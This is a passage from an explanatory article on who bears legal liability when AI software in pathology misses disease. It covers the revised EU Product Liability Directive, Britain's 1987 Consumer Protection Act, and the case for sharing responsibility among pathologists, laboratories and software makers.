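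If regulators did permit the same for tissue, the pathologist named on the report might have had no chance to prevent the error. It would be more useful to examine the laboratory's choice of cut-off, which groups of patients it excluded and the size of its audit. A hospital that cleared slides from a scanner on which it had never tested the software would be negligent, and that negligence would have little to do with anyone's skill at reading slides.

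A manufacturer that had sold the software on the promise that no pathologist was needed could no longer argue that one should have caught the error. A single miss would still not prove a defect, because every screening test misses some disease, but the company would have to show that the software's miss rate was acceptable for that use.

### The new European directive

The EU has made it easier to bring claims against software companies. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still govern versions sold before then.

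A patient will still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the claim is likely to be right. This could help a patient who cannot explain why a neural network missed a tumour, although not every missed tumour would count as evidence of a defect.

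The company also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. This suits AI better than a rule that covers only defects present on the day of sale. A hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control may take on the manufacturer's liability, which is a risk for departments that want to retrain a model on their own slides.

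The directive weakens a company's defence that the pathologist should have caught the error. If a defect in its product and a pathologist's mistake both contributed to the harm, the company still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of the money from others at fault. Each country's own law still governs claims against pathologists. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

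The new directive does not bind Britain. Its Consumer Protection Act dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the Act. The Law Commission of England and Wales has been reviewing the law, but for now a British patient has a stronger claim against a negligent pathologist than against the company whose software misled the pathologist.

### Whether the pathologist should carry it alone

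The main argument for leaving responsibility with the pathologist who signs the report is that the patient and the surgeon know whose diagnosis it is. The pathologist can read the history, order a stain or refuse to report an inadequate sample, and has a reason to take care because he or she will have to answer for the result. If the pathologist, the hospital and the software company shared responsibility, each might assume that one of the others was checking. Pathologists also have insurance, or an employer who covers claims, so an injured patient is likely to be compensated.

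About half of the pathologists in the 2019 international survey considered the pathologist mainly responsible for errors made when using AI. This view works well for an AI that marks suspicious glands, because a pathologist can judge the glands independently.

Holding the pathologist solely responsible works less well when they have little chance of catching the error. In the lung trial, unaided pathologists also misread most of the cases the AI got wrong. Blaming one person for mistakes that most competent colleagues would also miss will not prevent many of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled.

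Making pathologists solely responsible also gives developers and hospital managers less reason to prevent errors that pathologists can't prevent by being careful. The developer knows which patients and scanners its training data left out, and a hospital manager decides how many cases a pathologist must read in a day. King and colleagues concluded that pathologists who expect to take all the blame will probably re-read everything.

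A hospital could avoid most of the confusion that shared responsibility can cause by deciding who does what before it switches the software on. The pathologist would be responsible for the slides they read, including the decision to accept or reject the AI's flags. The laboratory would be responsible for testing the AI on its own scanner and monitoring it afterwards, and the company for defects and for failures it knew about and did not disclose. A contract along these lines could settle who reimburses whom, but it could not take away the patient's right to sue, and a small hospital may have little power to make a large software company sign it.

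Slides that no pathologist reads would need a firmer arrangement. A named pathologist could run the clearance programme and have the authority to stop it, while the laboratory accepted liability for each result. Blood tests already work in much this way. A laboratory director is responsible for how the laboratory measures potassium but is not expected to have looked at every tube.
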